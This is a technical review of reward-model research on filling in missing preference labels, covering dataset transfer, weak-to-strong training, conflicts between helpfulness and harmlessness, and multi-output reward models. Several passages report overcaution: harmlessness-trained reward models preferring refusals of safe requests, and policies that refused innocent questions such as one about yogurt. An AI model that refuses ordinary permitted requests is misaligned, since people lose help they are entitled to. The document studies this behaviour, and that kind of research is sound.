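Explicit models did better, sometimes far better, when the wording changed but the subject stayed the same. When the subject changed, implicit models did about as well or better, but the criterion changed in those tests too. UltraFeedback's labels reflect GPT-4's ratings of general quality, while the labels on the mathematics and code pairs reflect which solution is correct. The implicit models' ten-point lead on the mathematics and code pairs shows that they were better at predicting correctness, which may not be the label a developer wants to impute.

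Razin and colleagues also tested a rival explanation, that implicit models perform poorly because they must learn to write good responses as well as recognise them. They trained models to recognise routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. The implicit models identified the valid route in 99.3% of new pairs but produced no valid routes.

For imputation, the explicit kind is the safer choice when the target pairs cover familiar subjects but come from other language models.

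### Moving between real datasets

Le and colleagues trained each reward model on one dataset and tested it on two others for the same criterion. The helpfulness datasets were Anthropic's set, HelpSteer3 and UltraFeedback. The harmlessness datasets were Anthropic's red-team comparisons, PKU-SafeRLHF and RAIL, whose labels combine several criteria for responsible AI. The tests were zero-shot, meaning that they used no pairs from the target datasets for training or tuning.

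As a reference, they trained 8-billion-parameter models on each dataset's original labels. These are the accuracies for the model from Meta's Llama family.

| Criterion | Trained on | Tested on Anthropic | Tested on HelpSteer3 | Tested on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | Anthropic | 72.6% | 67.8% | 71.5% |
| Helpfulness | HelpSteer3 | 61.0% | 79.3% | 73.5% |
| Helpfulness | UltraFeedback | 64.7% | 71.3% | 77.3% |

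| Criterion | Trained on | Tested on Anthropic | Tested on PKU-SafeRLHF | Tested on RAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | Anthropic | 72.5% | 92.6% | 90.2% |
| Harmlessness | PKU-SafeRLHF | 64.9% | 89.3% | 81.2% |
| Harmlessness | RAIL | 70.2% | 96.5% | 91.1% |

The drop in score from training on a different dataset, which can be seen by reading down a column, averaged 5.2 points across the Llama models and a second family, Alibaba's Qwen. It was 8.4 points for helpfulness and 2.0 for harmlessness. On PKU-SafeRLHF, models trained on either of the other datasets beat the one trained on PKU-SafeRLHF itself. Perhaps people agree more closely across datasets on which response is less harmful than on which is more helpful.

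Transfer between two datasets also depends on the direction. The Llama model trained on HelpSteer3 scored 18 points lower on Anthropic's helpfulness pairs than on HelpSteer3, while the model trained on Anthropic's pairs lost only five points when applied to HelpSteer3.

#### Training on a smaller model's labels

Le and colleagues mainly studied weak-to-strong training, in which a small model labels data for a larger one, as a small-scale stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. They trained a small teacher on half of each source dataset and used it to impute labels for the other half. They then trained the large student on the teacher's predicted probabilities instead of the original labels.

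They compared ordinary training of this kind with three variants. Confidence-based training adds a loss term that favours confident predictions, so that the student copies fewer of the teacher's mistakes. In SEAM, the large model writes rationales based on stated principles and the small model chooses the final label. ANCHOR, their own method, penalises the student when its internal representations of responses drift far from those of the original language model.

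With Llama models and HelpSteer3 as the source, the results were as follows.

| Model | HelpSteer3 (source) | Anthropic helpfulness | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small teacher | 74.0% | 53.0% | 63.9% |
| Student, ordinary training | 75.7% | 54.4% | 68.7% |
| Student, confidence-based | 71.9% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| Student, SEAM | 58.4% | 62.9% | 70.1% |
| Student, ANCHOR | 77.6% | 61.2% | 71.8% |
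| Large model, original labels | 79.3% | 61.0% | 73.5% |

SEAM beat the teacher by ten points on Anthropic's pairs but fell almost 16 points behind it on the source dataset. When Qwen models learned from PKU-SafeRLHF, confidence-based training did the reverse by smaller margins, beating the teacher by 1.2 points on the source dataset and trailing it by 0.4 points on Anthropic's harmlessness pairs. A developer who picks a training method by its accuracy on held-out source pairs could easily pick the wrong one for filling in missing labels.

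ANCHOR gave the best balance overall, but it didn't always help. With Qwen models trained on HelpSteer3, it reached 56.8% on Anthropic's helpfulness pairs, below the small teacher's 59.4%. Even the large Qwen model trained on the original labels scored only 58.4% on these pairs, so a bigger model and better labels weren't enough for good transfer to this dataset.

Le and colleagues also separated two sources of error. On unseen datasets, ordinary students scored 6.4 points lower on average than large models trained on the target's own labels. About 5.2 points of that gap remained when large models were trained on the source's original labels, and the other 1.2 came from using the teacher's labels instead. More accurate labels on the source pairs would therefore have closed only a small part of the gap.

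Errors on pairs also affected the choice among several responses. Given four candidates per UltraFeedback prompt, an ordinary student trained on UltraFeedback chose the best one 53.6% of the time, compared with 45.2% for a student trained on HelpSteer3.

#### How far the criterion stayed the same

Each of these comparisons stays within one broad criterion, but the labelling rules differ. For example, people labelled Anthropic's set and HelpSteer3, while GPT-4 rated UltraFeedback. Le and colleagues acknowledge that prompts, response styles and labelling policies change together, so their results can't show how much each contributed. The rewriting experiments show that changes in wording or language alone can cause a loss of four points or more. The average loss of 8.4 points for helpfulness could therefore come largely from input shift, largely from different ideas of helpfulness, or from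 both.

A comparison of humour datasets shows the same problem. *lmfaoooo at SemEval-2026 Task 1* (2026) describes a model trained on Reddit jokes that correctly predicted 83% of preferences on other Reddit jokes, but only 52% and 51% on two other datasets. Models trained on those two datasets transferred better to the Reddit jokes, with 72% and 61%. All three datasets record which joke is funnier, but their audiences may not find the same things funny.

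Some benchmarks change the meaning of "better" on purpose. For *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) wrote prompts for existing sets of responses so that a particular response became the only suitable one. The best of 24 reward models identified it 49.3% of the time. This measures how well reward models adapt to a preference expressed in the prompt, and can't be used to estimate their accuracy on a fixed criterion.

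### Training only on harmful requests

Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) report an early example of a reward model failing outside its source data in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*. To measure harmfulness automatically, they trained a model on Anthropic's red-team conversations, which the red-teamers had scored from 0 (not harmful) to 4. The model also gave high harmfulness scores to responses to ordinary instructions, including a harmless explanation of why cycling pollutes less than driving.

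Bianchi and colleagues attributed this to the training data, which contained only red-team questions. Answering such questions fully often means doing harm, so the model learned to score helpful answers as harmful. They added 2,000 helpful examples from Open Assistant to the training data with a score of 0. The new model gave low scores to ordinary responses and still produced the same pattern of results on dangerous requests. The correction took little work because they could assume that ordinary helpful answers were harmless. It would be less reliable for a criterion such as truthfulness, where ordinary answers are often wrong.

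This model scored each response separately, and an error shared by both responses in a pair cancels out in the difference between their scores. A preference label would be wrong only if the error was larger for the better response.

Tanwar and Atanasova's results suggest that reward models trained only on harmlessness can favor refusals even when a request is safe. They trained models on Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons and tested them on XSTest, which contains dangerous requests and safe ones that sound dangerous, such as how to kill weeds. The models preferred the refusal in 98.7% of pairs where refusing was right, but preferred the answer in only 5.8% of pairs where answering was right.

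The second figure partly reflects a criterion other than harmlessness, because the benchmark's label records which response is better overall. Neither a refusal nor a correct answer about weeds is harmful, so a judgment of harmlessness alone would be close to a tie. Still, a developer who used these models to fill in harmlessness labels for Anthropic's helpfulness set could end up with labels that favour refusals almost everywhere. The models were small, from the GPT-2 and SmolLM2 families, and larger ones may handle such requests better.

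### What the training pairs can determine

These failures share a mathematical cause, which Pukdee and colleagues analyse without reference to any particular criterion. They show that Bradley–Terry training finds the scores whose predicted probabilities are closest to people's choices, averaged over the pairs in the training data. If people's choices fit the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, unlimited data gives the right probabilities for the kinds of pairs in the training set. Otherwise, the learned scores depend on which pairs the training set contains.

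For example, suppose annotators prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each 60% of the time. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle. If the source pairs include only A against B and B against C, training fits both perfectly, with a margin of 0.41 for each. The margin between A and C is then 0.81, so the model predicts that A beats C 69% of the time, but A wins only 40% of the time. This error occurs even though the annotators apply the same rule to every pair, and more source labels would not correct it.

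Even when the formula fits, the source pairs may say little about the differences that matter in the target pairs. Pukdee and colleagues measure this with a quantity called connectivity. Take any two scoring rules, f and g, that the reward model could learn, and write Δf and Δg for the margins they give to a pair. Connectivity is the smallest possible value of

(average of (Δf − Δg)² over training pairs) / (average of (Δf − Δg)² over test pairs)

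If this ratio is close to zero, some pair of rules gives nearly the same margins throughout the training data but very different margins on the test pairs. The training labels provide little basis for choosing between the two rules, although the choice strongly affects the imputed labels. When the training and test pairs have the same distribution, the ratio is 1.

In one example, responses differ in two unrelated features, length and correctness. In the test pairs, the differences in length and correctness each have a variance of 1. In the training pairs, the difference in length also has a variance of 1, but the two responses are nearly always equally correct, and the difference in correctness has a variance of 0.04. Two rules that disagree only about the weight of correctness will differ 25 times as much on the test pairs as on the training pairs, so connectivity, which quantifies the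 coverage condition from the previous section, is 0.04.

Computing connectivity requires only the text of the pairs, not labels, so a developer can compare possible source datasets before paying for annotation. For a simple scoring layer on fixed representations, the calculation reduces to finding the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix. More flexible reward models can learn more rules, so their connectivity can't be higher.

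Pukdee and colleagues trained simple scoring layers on real data, using 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets, and tested all the layers on UltraFeedback pairs. The HH-RLHF dataset combines Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons.

| Training data | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Average margin | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 3.3 | 10.8 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.9 | 10.5 | 74.8% |
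| SHP | 15.1 | 8.8 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 9.0 | 11.3 | 82.2% |

Among the three outside datasets, SHP had the highest connectivity and accuracy. Pukdee and colleagues suggest the other two concentrate on safety, whereas UltraFeedback covers general instructions. They attribute UltraFeedback's lead over SHP to larger margins in UltraFeedback. But HH-RLHF had nearly four times the connectivity of PKU-SafeRLHF and slightly lower accuracy. In the researchers' simulations, high connectivity likewise didn't guarantee good accuracy, although low connectivity reliably went with poor accuracy.

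The absolute connectivity values also call for caution. UltraFeedback's connectivity with its own test pairs should be near 1, but the estimate was about 0.0009. Searching for the worst case among thousands of dimensions with a limited sample may make the estimate far too low. The measure is probably more useful for ranking source datasets than for predicting the accuracy of the imputed labels.

This experiment changes the labelling criteria as well as the inputs, so it does not isolate input shift either. HH-RLHF mixes two criteria, SHP's labels come from Reddit votes, and another reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, relabelled the test pairs. Even for the model trained on UltraFeedback, the training and test labels came from different judges. Part of the four-to-eight-point gap between that model and the others may come from differences in what counts as a better response.

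PKU-SafeRLHF's separate helpfulness labels would allow a more direct test of a reward model trained on Anthropic's helpfulness set. Le and colleagues used PKU-SafeRLHF only for harmlessness, and Pukdee and colleagues used it only for training, so neither ran this test. A second model, trained on some of PKU-SafeRLHF's own helpfulness labels, would show how predictable those labels are. Annotators would have to relabel some of the PKU-SafeRLHF pairs under Anthropic's instructions to separate input shift from any difference between the two projects' instructions.

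## Reward models tested against labels for another criterion

Red-team pairs lack helpfulness labels, so researchers usually compare a helpfulness model's predictions with the pairs' harmlessness labels. This cross-criterion accuracy has ranged from almost 0% to more than 70%, depending on the model and the test. It is not obvious what either extreme means for imputing labels.

### Training on one of Anthropic's two sets

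Bai and colleagues trained reward models on eleven mixtures of their helpfulness and harmlessness (red-team) comparisons, from all helpfulness to all harmlessness in steps of ten percentage points. Each mixture contained 42,000 comparisons because that was how many red-team comparisons they had. They then tested each model on both kinds of comparison.

Models trained only on one criterion's labels scored "significantly worse than chance" on the other's. A model that had learned nothing relevant would match about half of the labels. These models usually gave the higher score to the response the labels marked as worse, so what they had learned did predict the labels, but in reverse. Bai and colleagues took this as evidence that the two criteria are anti-correlated, meaning that a response better on one tends to be worse on the other.

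Models trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons could do well on both, and larger models were less sensitive to the proportions. When Bai and colleagues raised the weight of the harmlessness comparisons in the training loss from 1 to 10, helpfulness accuracy fell by 7.4% in a model with 13 million parameters and by 1.5% in one with 52 billion.

Bai and colleagues suggest that a model trained on both sets may in effect classify the conversation first and then score the response accordingly. The two kinds of conversation are fairly easy to tell apart. In another experiment, they measured how far a conversation's internal representation lay from those of ordinary helpfulness conversations. With the best model, a randomly chosen red-team conversation lay further away than a randomly chosen helpfulness conversation about 85% of the time. Giving the detector ten harmful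 examples raised this to 94%. Telling the two kinds apart helps a model fit its training data only when that data includes both.

The below-chance results on the two sets may have different causes. In a red-team pair, one response often does more of what the user asked and is more harmful for that reason, so helpfulness and harmlessness are likely to conflict. In most helpfulness pairs, neither response is dangerous, and harmlessness hardly distinguishes them. A model that judged only harmlessness would therefore match about half of the helpfulness labels. A much lower score suggests that the model has also learned to prefer brief or evasive answers, which people asking for help tend to dislike.

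### What a score below chance can mean

Simple algebra shows how much we can learn from a cross-criterion score. Let a be the probability that the model is right about its own criterion on the test pairs. Let g be the share of those pairs on which the human labels for the two criteria favour the same response.

Each pair has only two responses, so the model's verdict can match the other criterion's label in two ways. Either the model is right and the criteria agree, or the model is wrong and the criteria conflict. If the model's errors are independent of whether the criteria agree, then

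cross-criterion accuracy = ag + (1 − a)(1 − g)

Suppose a helpfulness model is right about helpfulness 75% of the time, and the helpfulness and harmlessness labels agree on 300 of 1,000 pairs. The model matches the harmlessness label on the 225 agreeing pairs where it is right about helpfulness and on the 175 conflicting pairs where it is wrong. That makes 400 matches, or 40%, which is below chance.

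| Accuracy on own criterion (a) | Criteria agree on 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 42% | 46% | 50% | 54% | 58% |
| 75% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 70% |
| 90% | 18% | 34% | 50% | 66% | 82% |
| 100% | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |

When helpfulness and harmlessness labels disagree on most pairs, a more accurate helpfulness model scores lower on harmlessness. If they agree on 30% of pairs, raising the model's accuracy on helpfulness from 60% to 90% lowers its accuracy on harmlessness from 46% to 34%. If they agree on exactly half, its accuracy on harmlessness is 50%, whatever its accuracy on helpfulness.

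The formula also gives the same result if a and g are swapped. A model that predicts helpfulness labels correctly only 30% of the time, on pairs where the criteria agree 75% of the time, has the same cross-criterion score of 40% as the model in the worked example. It would be useless for imputing helpfulness labels, while the model in the worked example might be acceptable.

Independence is a strong assumption. Without it, the cross-criterion accuracy in the worked example could range from 5%, if all 250 of the model's errors fell on agreements, to 55%, if they all fell on conflicts. Errors could well cluster on conflicts. For example, a model trained on Anthropic's helpfulness labels may favour refusals where the BeaverTails definition of helpfulness would favour compliance. By that definition, the model would make helpfulness errors on many conflicts, and each error would raise its harmlessness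 score.

A below-chance score therefore shows that the model's predictions can't replace labels on the other criterion. Imputation depends on whether the model predicts its own criterion correctly, which the score alone can't show. Determining this requires a or g from another source, such as pairs labelled on both criteria, which provide both values.

### Meta's helpfulness and safety models

In *Llama 2*, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety, Meta's counterpart to harmlessness. Annotators had compared responses under separate guidelines for the two criteria and recorded how strongly they preferred the response they chose. The results on held-out pairs look quite different from Anthropic's.

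| Test labels | Reward model | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better or unsure | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | Helpfulness | 80.7% | 67.5% | 60.9% | 54.7% | 63.2% |
| Helpfulness | Safety | 64.6% | 57.5% | 53.8% | 52.2% | 56.2% |
| Safety | Safety | 94.3% | 76.3% | 65.7% | 55.3% | 64.5% |
| Safety | Helpfulness | 89.9% | 73.2% | 63.8% | 54.5% | 62.8% |

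Each model did best on its own criterion, but both scored above chance on the other. The helpfulness model came within two percentage points of the safety model on safety labels.

The averages understate the difference between the models because they include many pairs that annotators found nearly equal. On helpfulness, the two models were 2.5 points apart on pairs with a negligible preference and 16 points apart on pairs where one response was significantly better. On safety, the gaps were 0.8 and 4.4 points. Comparing models on clear preferences is therefore more informative than comparing them on all pairs, but it leaves out the close cases that imputation also has to label.

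Both models were trained on a mix of helpfulness and safety data. The helpfulness model was trained on all of Meta's helpfulness comparisons, plus samples from its safety comparisons and from public datasets. The safety model was trained mainly on Meta's safety comparisons and Anthropic's red-team set, with 10% of its data coming from helpfulness comparisons. Touvron and colleagues found this 10% especially useful on pairs where both responses were safe.

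The safety comparisons in the helpfulness model's training data may help explain its 62.8% accuracy on the safety labels. Suppose the model judged only helpfulness, as accurately on the safety pairs as on Meta's helpfulness pairs (a = 0.632). By the formula, the two criteria would then have to agree on about 98% of the safety pairs to produce that 62.8%. That seems unlikely for prompts that annotators wrote to provoke unsafe answers. More likely, the model had learned about safety from the safety comparisons, or it judged helpfulness more accurately on the safety pairs than on the helpfulness pairs.

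Meta's safety pairs probably contained fewer conflicts than Anthropic's red-team pairs. Both responses were safe in 47% of Meta's pairs, both were unsafe in 35%, and only 18% contrasted a safe response with an unsafe one. When both responses are safe, annotators may well choose the one that answers better, so the safety label comes close to a helpfulness label. Touvron and colleagues also excluded every pair in which annotators had preferred an unsafe response to a safe one, because they believed that people would also find the safer response better.

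They attribute the difference between the two models to a tension between being as helpful as possible and refusing unsafe requests. A single reward model would have to distinguish adversarial prompts from ordinary ones as well as choose the better response, so they kept the two models separate.

SteamSHP-XL, an outside model in the same comparison, is much closer to a narrow helpfulness model. Its developers trained it on Reddit votes and Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons, and it matched 66.8% of Anthropic's helpfulness labels and 34.2% of its harmlessness labels. Under the independence assumption, a perfect judge of helpfulness would get the same harmlessness result if the two criteria agreed on 34% of the red-team pairs, as would a judge who is right 75% of the time if they agreed on 18%.

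Reversing the verdicts of a helpfulness model like SteamSHP-XL is a poor way to get harmlessness labels. On Anthropic's red-team pairs, it would raise accuracy from 34.2% to 65.8%, compared with 74.7% for Meta's safety model. On Meta's own safety labels, it would raise accuracy from 43.8% to only 56.2%. Reversal would work even less well for Anthropic's helpfulness set, where the missing harmlessness labels mostly concern ordinary requests. Given two responses to a cooking question, for example, the reversed model would label the less helpful one as less harmful.

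### Fifty-four small reward models

Tanwar and Atanasova ran a more controlled comparison. They trained reward models from six language models, three from the GPT-2 family and three from SmolLM2, on Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons, its harmlessness comparisons, or both. Repeating each run with three random seeds gave 54 reward models. On held-out pairs of the kind they were trained on, the helpful-only models matched 69–75% of the labels and the harmless-only models matched 70–74%.

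The reward models differed far more on outside benchmarks. Each test in the table offers two responses, so guessing would score 50%.

| Test | What the better response does | Harmless-only | Helpful-only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval Easy | Answers an ordinary request well | 17.8% | 87.4% | 88.4% |
| AlpacaEval Hard | Answers an ordinary request well | 15.9% | 95.6% | 94.2% |
| LLMBar, four adversarial sets | Follows the instruction, though the other looks better | 64–74% | 21–41% | 21–43% |
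| Refusals Dangerous | Refuses a dangerous request | 95.8% | 0.2% | 41.6% |
| Refusals Offensive | Refuses an offensive request | 99.0% | 18.7% | 87.0% |
| XSTest, should refuse | Refuses an unsafe request | 98.7% | 11.5% | 86.1% |
| XSTest, should respond | Answers a safe request that sounds unsafe | 5.8% | 91.4% | 63.9% |

The harmless-only models scored the weaker response higher in about five out of six AlpacaEval pairs. As with XSTest's safe requests, there is probably little harm to compare in most of these pairs, so there is no meaningful value of g to put into the formula. The low scores do show that the models tend to favor the weaker response when the two responses don't differ much in harm.

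On the adversarial LLMBar sets, the harmless-only models beat the helpful-only ones by more than 20 points. Tanwar and Atanasova conclude that harmlessness training makes a reward model more robust to misleading responses. A simpler explanation is that helpfulness training rewards an eager, polished style and harmlessness training penalises it. Harmless-only models would then fail when the polished response is better, as in AlpacaEval, and succeed when it is worse, as in LLMBar. The scores of the two kinds of model do nearly mirror each other, at 74% and 23% on the LLMBar set with the highest harmless-only score. A reward model can thus score above chance on another criterion because a surface feature happens to correlate with that criterion's labels.

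The 0.2% on dangerous requests is the lowest cross-criterion score in any of these studies. With a score this low, a and g can be related without assuming independence. If the model's verdicts almost never match the other criterion's label, the model must be right on its own criterion in almost every case where the two labels conflict and wrong in almost every case where they agree. Its accuracy on its own criterion must therefore be almost equal to the share of cases where the labels conflict.

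That share depends on the annotators' definition of helpfulness, which can't be determined from the refusal labels. The helpful-only models were right about helpfulness 99.8% of the time if annotators followed the BeaverTails rule and found the compliant answer more helpful in every pair, but 0.2% of the time if they followed Anthropic's guidance and preferred the refusal in every pair.

#### What the mixed models retained

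Tanwar and Atanasova measured how much of the two single-criterion models' ability remained after joint training. They defined retention as the proportion of cases judged correctly by at least one of those models that the mixed model also judged correctly. Retention averaged 57% on helpfulness tests and 62% on harmlessness tests. It was high for plain instruction-following (96% on AlpacaEval Hard) and for refusing offensive requests (87%), but only 24–48% on the adversarial LLMBar sets.

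Retention is not fully independent of the mixed model's ordinary accuracy. Where the two specialists give opposite verdicts, one of them must be right, so nearly every pair enters the calculation and retention approaches accuracy. On the dangerous requests, for example, retention is 43% and accuracy is 42%. On tests with two responses, a mixed model that guessed at random would retain about half of the correct verdicts.

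The mixed models matched 64–73% of held-out labels from Anthropic's combined data, somewhat below the specialists' results on their own sets. The largest SmolLM2 model reached 73.2% when trained on both sets, compared with 74.5% and 73.8% for its two specialists, while the smallest dropped further, from about 70% to 64%. This agrees with Bai and colleagues' finding that size helps, so results from models this small may exaggerate the problem for larger ones.

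### Inside the reward models

Tanwar and Atanasova also examined whether the two criteria rely on the same parts of the network. For each reward model, they selected the 10% of neurons with the highest average activation on its criterion's data. About 50% of the neurons selected for either criterion were selected for both, compared with 30% for random selections that took the same proportion from each layer.

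In the mixed models, setting the activations of these shared neurons to zero lowered accuracy by 10 points on harmlessness tests and 4.4 points on helpfulness tests. Removing the neurons selected for only one criterion lowered it by at most 1.2 points. The shared group's size is not enough to explain this gap, since an overlap of 50% makes it only about twice as large as each of the others.

Next, they copied the shared neurons' activations from each specialist into the mixed model. They scored the result +1 if both specialists' activations raised accuracy or both lowered it, and −1 if one raised it and the other lowered it. On harmlessness tests, the average was −0.50 for shared neurons and +0.38 for random ones. On helpfulness tests, the averages were only −0.04 and +0.09. The two specialists seem to use some of the same features with opposite effects, at least when the choice is between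 refusing and answering. This would explain why a specialist's predictions are so consistently the reverse of the other criterion's labels.

Another experiment by Tanwar and Atanasova is less convincing. Removing helpfulness neurons from the helpful-only models lowered their accuracy on helpfulness tests by about 7 points and raised it on harmlessness tests by about 5. The researchers infer that these neurons suppress the opposing criterion, but the same pattern would appear without any suppression. Any damage that makes a model's verdicts more random will move its accuracy towards 50%, and the helpful-only models started far above 50% on AlpacaEval and far below it on most refusal tests. The scores the models assigned also bunched closer to zero after the neurons were removed, as they would if the models had been weakened generally.

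A reward model can also lose information about a criterion instead of using it in reverse. In *Probing Preference Representations*, Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025) froze existing reward models and trained a simple classifier on their internal representations to tell harmful responses from harmless ones. The classifier was right 54.5% of the time with UltraRM-13B, a reward model trained partly on UltraFeedback, and 78.1% of the time with Meta's Llama 2 chat model of the same size. On helpfulness, accuracy was 74.5% with UltraRM and 61.3% with the chat model.

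A much smaller reward model, RM-Gemma-2B, also scored exactly 54.5%, which suggests that both classifiers put every response in the larger class. Preference training does not always have this effect, since another reward model in the study, GPM-LLaMA-3.1-8B, reached 90.9% on harmlessness, ten points above the ordinary chat model used for comparison.

The probe measures what a classifier can extract from single responses, not which response the reward model scores higher. It's still useful to a developer who wants to add a harmlessness output to an existing helpfulness model. SteamSHP-XL's reversed rankings of Anthropic's red-team pairs carry some information about harm, whereas Huo and colleagues found that a simple classifier could recover little such information from UltraRM.

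### How often two criteria agree

Interpreting any of these scores requires g, the rate at which human labels for the two criteria agree. The closest published measurements on dialogue compare reward models instead of human labels. In October 2026, *Which Preferences to Train On?* reported how often two reward models ranked a pair of responses in the same order. The responses came from a language model that had not been optimised for either criterion. The last column gives the Spearman correlation between the two models' scores, which ranges from −1 for reversed rankings to 1 for identical rankings.

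| Prompts | Criteria | Same order | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's two sets | Harmlessness and helpfulness | 26.0% | −0.65 |
| BeaverTails | Harmlessness and helpfulness | 26.1% | −0.66 |
| BeaverTails | Humour and helpfulness | 35.6% | −0.43 |
| Anthropic's two sets | Humour and helpfulness | 38.3% | −0.35 |
| Reddit posts to summarise | Summary quality and faithfulness | 43.6% | −0.19 |

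The 26% figure does not give the value of g for dialogue, because it combines real conflicts with the reward models' own errors. The helpfulness and harmlessness scores come from GPT-2 large models, each trained on one of Anthropic's sets. Tanwar and Atanasova's models of the same type matched 69% of helpfulness labels and 72% of harmlessness labels. If two models with those accuracies made independent errors, they would agree on about 42% of pairs even if the criteria conflicted on every pair, so their agreement could not fall to 26%.

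Noise in the human labels may account for part of the gap. A model can match the majority view more often than it matches one annotator's recorded choice, so its true accuracy may be well above 70%. The two models' errors may also be linked. For example, if one model favours detail or refusal and the other penalises it, they would disagree even on pairs where human labels for the two criteria agree.

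There is some evidence for linked errors. *Which Preferences to Train On?* reports that policies trained with a heavy weight on harmlessness refused innocent questions, including one about the health benefits of yogurt. The harmlessness model used in training rewarded these refusals, while a second harmlessness model, not used in training, penalised them. Since both models scored the same criterion, this points to an error about harmlessness itself. The almost identical agreement on the two sets of dialogue prompts is also suspicious, because real conflicts should be less common in Anthropic's sets, which include many everyday requests, than in the BeaverTails prompts, which are mostly harmful.

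The humour score comes from a classifier that favours short, casual replies, so its disagreement with helpfulness may largely reflect length. For summaries, agreement between quality and faithfulness is close to 50%, and using a different quality model barely changed it (43.8%). A summary-quality score would therefore be almost useless for imputing faithfulness labels, even if reversed.

Bai and colleagues also found that large reward models could learn to judge summaries alongside helpfulness and harmlessness without losing accuracy on either task. They conclude that the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness is relatively unusual. But the summary experiment combined different tasks rather than comparing two criteria on the same responses, so it gives no estimate of g.

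Human labels on both criteria for the same pairs would provide that estimate, but only for pairs like those in the sample. An active-learning method such as Vu and colleagues' selects the labels expected to change the policy most, so the pairs it chooses may contain a quite different share of conflicts from a random sample.

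## Training one model on several partly labelled criteria

A developer can train one network on all the criteria instead of a separate reward model for each. The network gives every response one score per criterion, and training skips any missing labels. The developer then fills in each missing label as before, by comparing the two responses' scores on that criterion.

### One output for each criterion

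A single representation h(x, y) of the prompt x and response y serves every criterion. Each criterion k has its own set of weights, w_k, known as a head. Its score is the inner product

r_k(x, y) = ⟨w_k, h(x, y)⟩

Li, Liu and Bilen (2021), in *Learning Multiple Dense Prediction Tasks from Partially Annotated Data*, give the basic loss for training of this kind on images. With Bradley–Terry penalties, it becomes

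L = (1/N) Σᵢ (1/|Tᵢ|) Σ_{k in Tᵢ} −ln σ(r_k(preferred) − r_k(other))

where N is the number of pairs and Tᵢ is the set of criteria on which pair i has a label. The other criteria drop out of the sum, so this is a masked loss. Dividing by |Tᵢ|, the number of labels, gives a pair with five labels the same total weight as a pair with one. The method is still in use: *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) describes a network that learns to recover ratings from random noise, with a loss that covers only the rated criteria.

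Take one of Anthropic's red-team pairs, which is labelled only to show that response B is less harmful than response A. Suppose the network currently gives these scores.

| Output | Response A | Response B | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 1.2 | 0.4 | none |
| Harmlessness | 0.3 | 0.8 | B is better |

B leads on harmlessness by 0.5, which gives a 62% probability that B is preferred on that criterion and a loss of 0.47. Training adjusts the harmlessness weights and the shared network to widen B's lead. It does not change the helpfulness weights, because the helpfulness scores do not contribute to the loss.

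The helpfulness scores can still move, because they depend on the shared representation. Let d be h(x, B) − h(x, A), and imagine that training could adjust d directly. A small step of size η adds 0.38 × η × w_harmless to d, where 0.38 is the probability the model gave to the wrong response. B's helpfulness margin over A then changes by

0.38 × η × ⟨w_helpful, w_harmless⟩

If the two heads use the same features with opposite signs, the inner product is negative, and training on the harmlessness label moves the helpfulness prediction further towards A. This is appropriate if the two criteria conflict on the pair, but wrong for a pair like the bribery example, where annotators preferred the refusal on both criteria. The red-team set has no helpfulness labels to correct the error.

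Masked training doesn't solve the coverage problem. As Li and colleagues point out, the shared layers learn from every example, but each head learns only from examples with its own label. With Anthropic's data, the helpfulness head would never train on a red-team pair. The harmlessness head would also have less influence on the shared layers, because a random batch of 256 pairs would contain only about 70 harmlessness labels.

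### ArmoRM's nineteen outputs

ArmoRM, from Wang and colleagues' 2024 paper on interpretable preferences, has 19 outputs trained on eight datasets with about 585,000 rated examples in total. About 17% of the possible ratings exist, since a HelpSteer response, for example, has only five ratings and a BeaverTails response has one. The loss is the squared difference between the predicted and actual ratings, with missing ratings left out.

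The datasets used different scales, so Wang and colleagues converted every rating to a number between 0 and 1. BeaverTails' "safe" and "unsafe" labels became 1 and 0. Wang and colleagues also gave similar criteria separate outputs, such as HelpSteer's helpfulness and UltraFeedback's helpfulness, or HelpSteer's correctness and UltraFeedback's truthfulness, because the raters and instructions differed. This avoids mixing labelling rules but leaves more labels missing, and a developer who wants one helpfulness label per pair has to decide which output to trust.

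Wang and colleagues froze the underlying network, an 8-billion-parameter reward model from the Llama family, and trained only the heads. The masked loss then splits into 19 separate linear regressions on the same stored representations, each fitted to its own labels, so the heads can't affect each other. ArmoRM is in effect a set of narrow reward models with a common base, so its results don't show whether learning one criterion helps with another.

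A second, smaller network combines the 19 scores into one overall score, weighting them according to the prompt, so safety can count for more on a dangerous request than on a maths problem. Most of the scores were correlated with verbosity, so Wang and colleagues subtracted from each one a multiple of the verbosity score, chosen to remove the correlation on UltraFeedback.

The combined model scored 89.0 on RewardBench, a test of choosing the better of two responses, compared with 83.6 for the reward model it was built on. Part of the gain may come from the ten preference datasets used to train the weighting network. RewardBench also tests only the combined score, while imputation depends on the scores for individual criteria. For example, the BeaverTails safety output would need to be accurate on HelpSteer responses, which nobody had rated for safety.

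### Adding overall preferences

*Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* describes SMORM, a method that trains several output heads on a shared network. One head gives an overall score and is trained on ordinary preference pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss. The other heads predict ratings on separate criteria and are trained with a squared-error loss. Both losses update the shared network, so both kinds of data affect all the heads' outputs. A developer can combine a small set of detailed ratings with a large set of simple comparisons, even if the two sets have no responses in common.

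The table shows RewardBench accuracy for the average of the rating heads, with and without the overall comparisons.

| Base model | Rated data | Overall comparisons | Ratings only | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | HelpSteer2 | 40,000 | 55.8% | 65.4% |
| Gemma 2B | UltraFeedback | 400,000 | 50.6% | 63.6% |
| Mistral 7B | HelpSteer2 | 40,000 | 66.0% | 79.9% |
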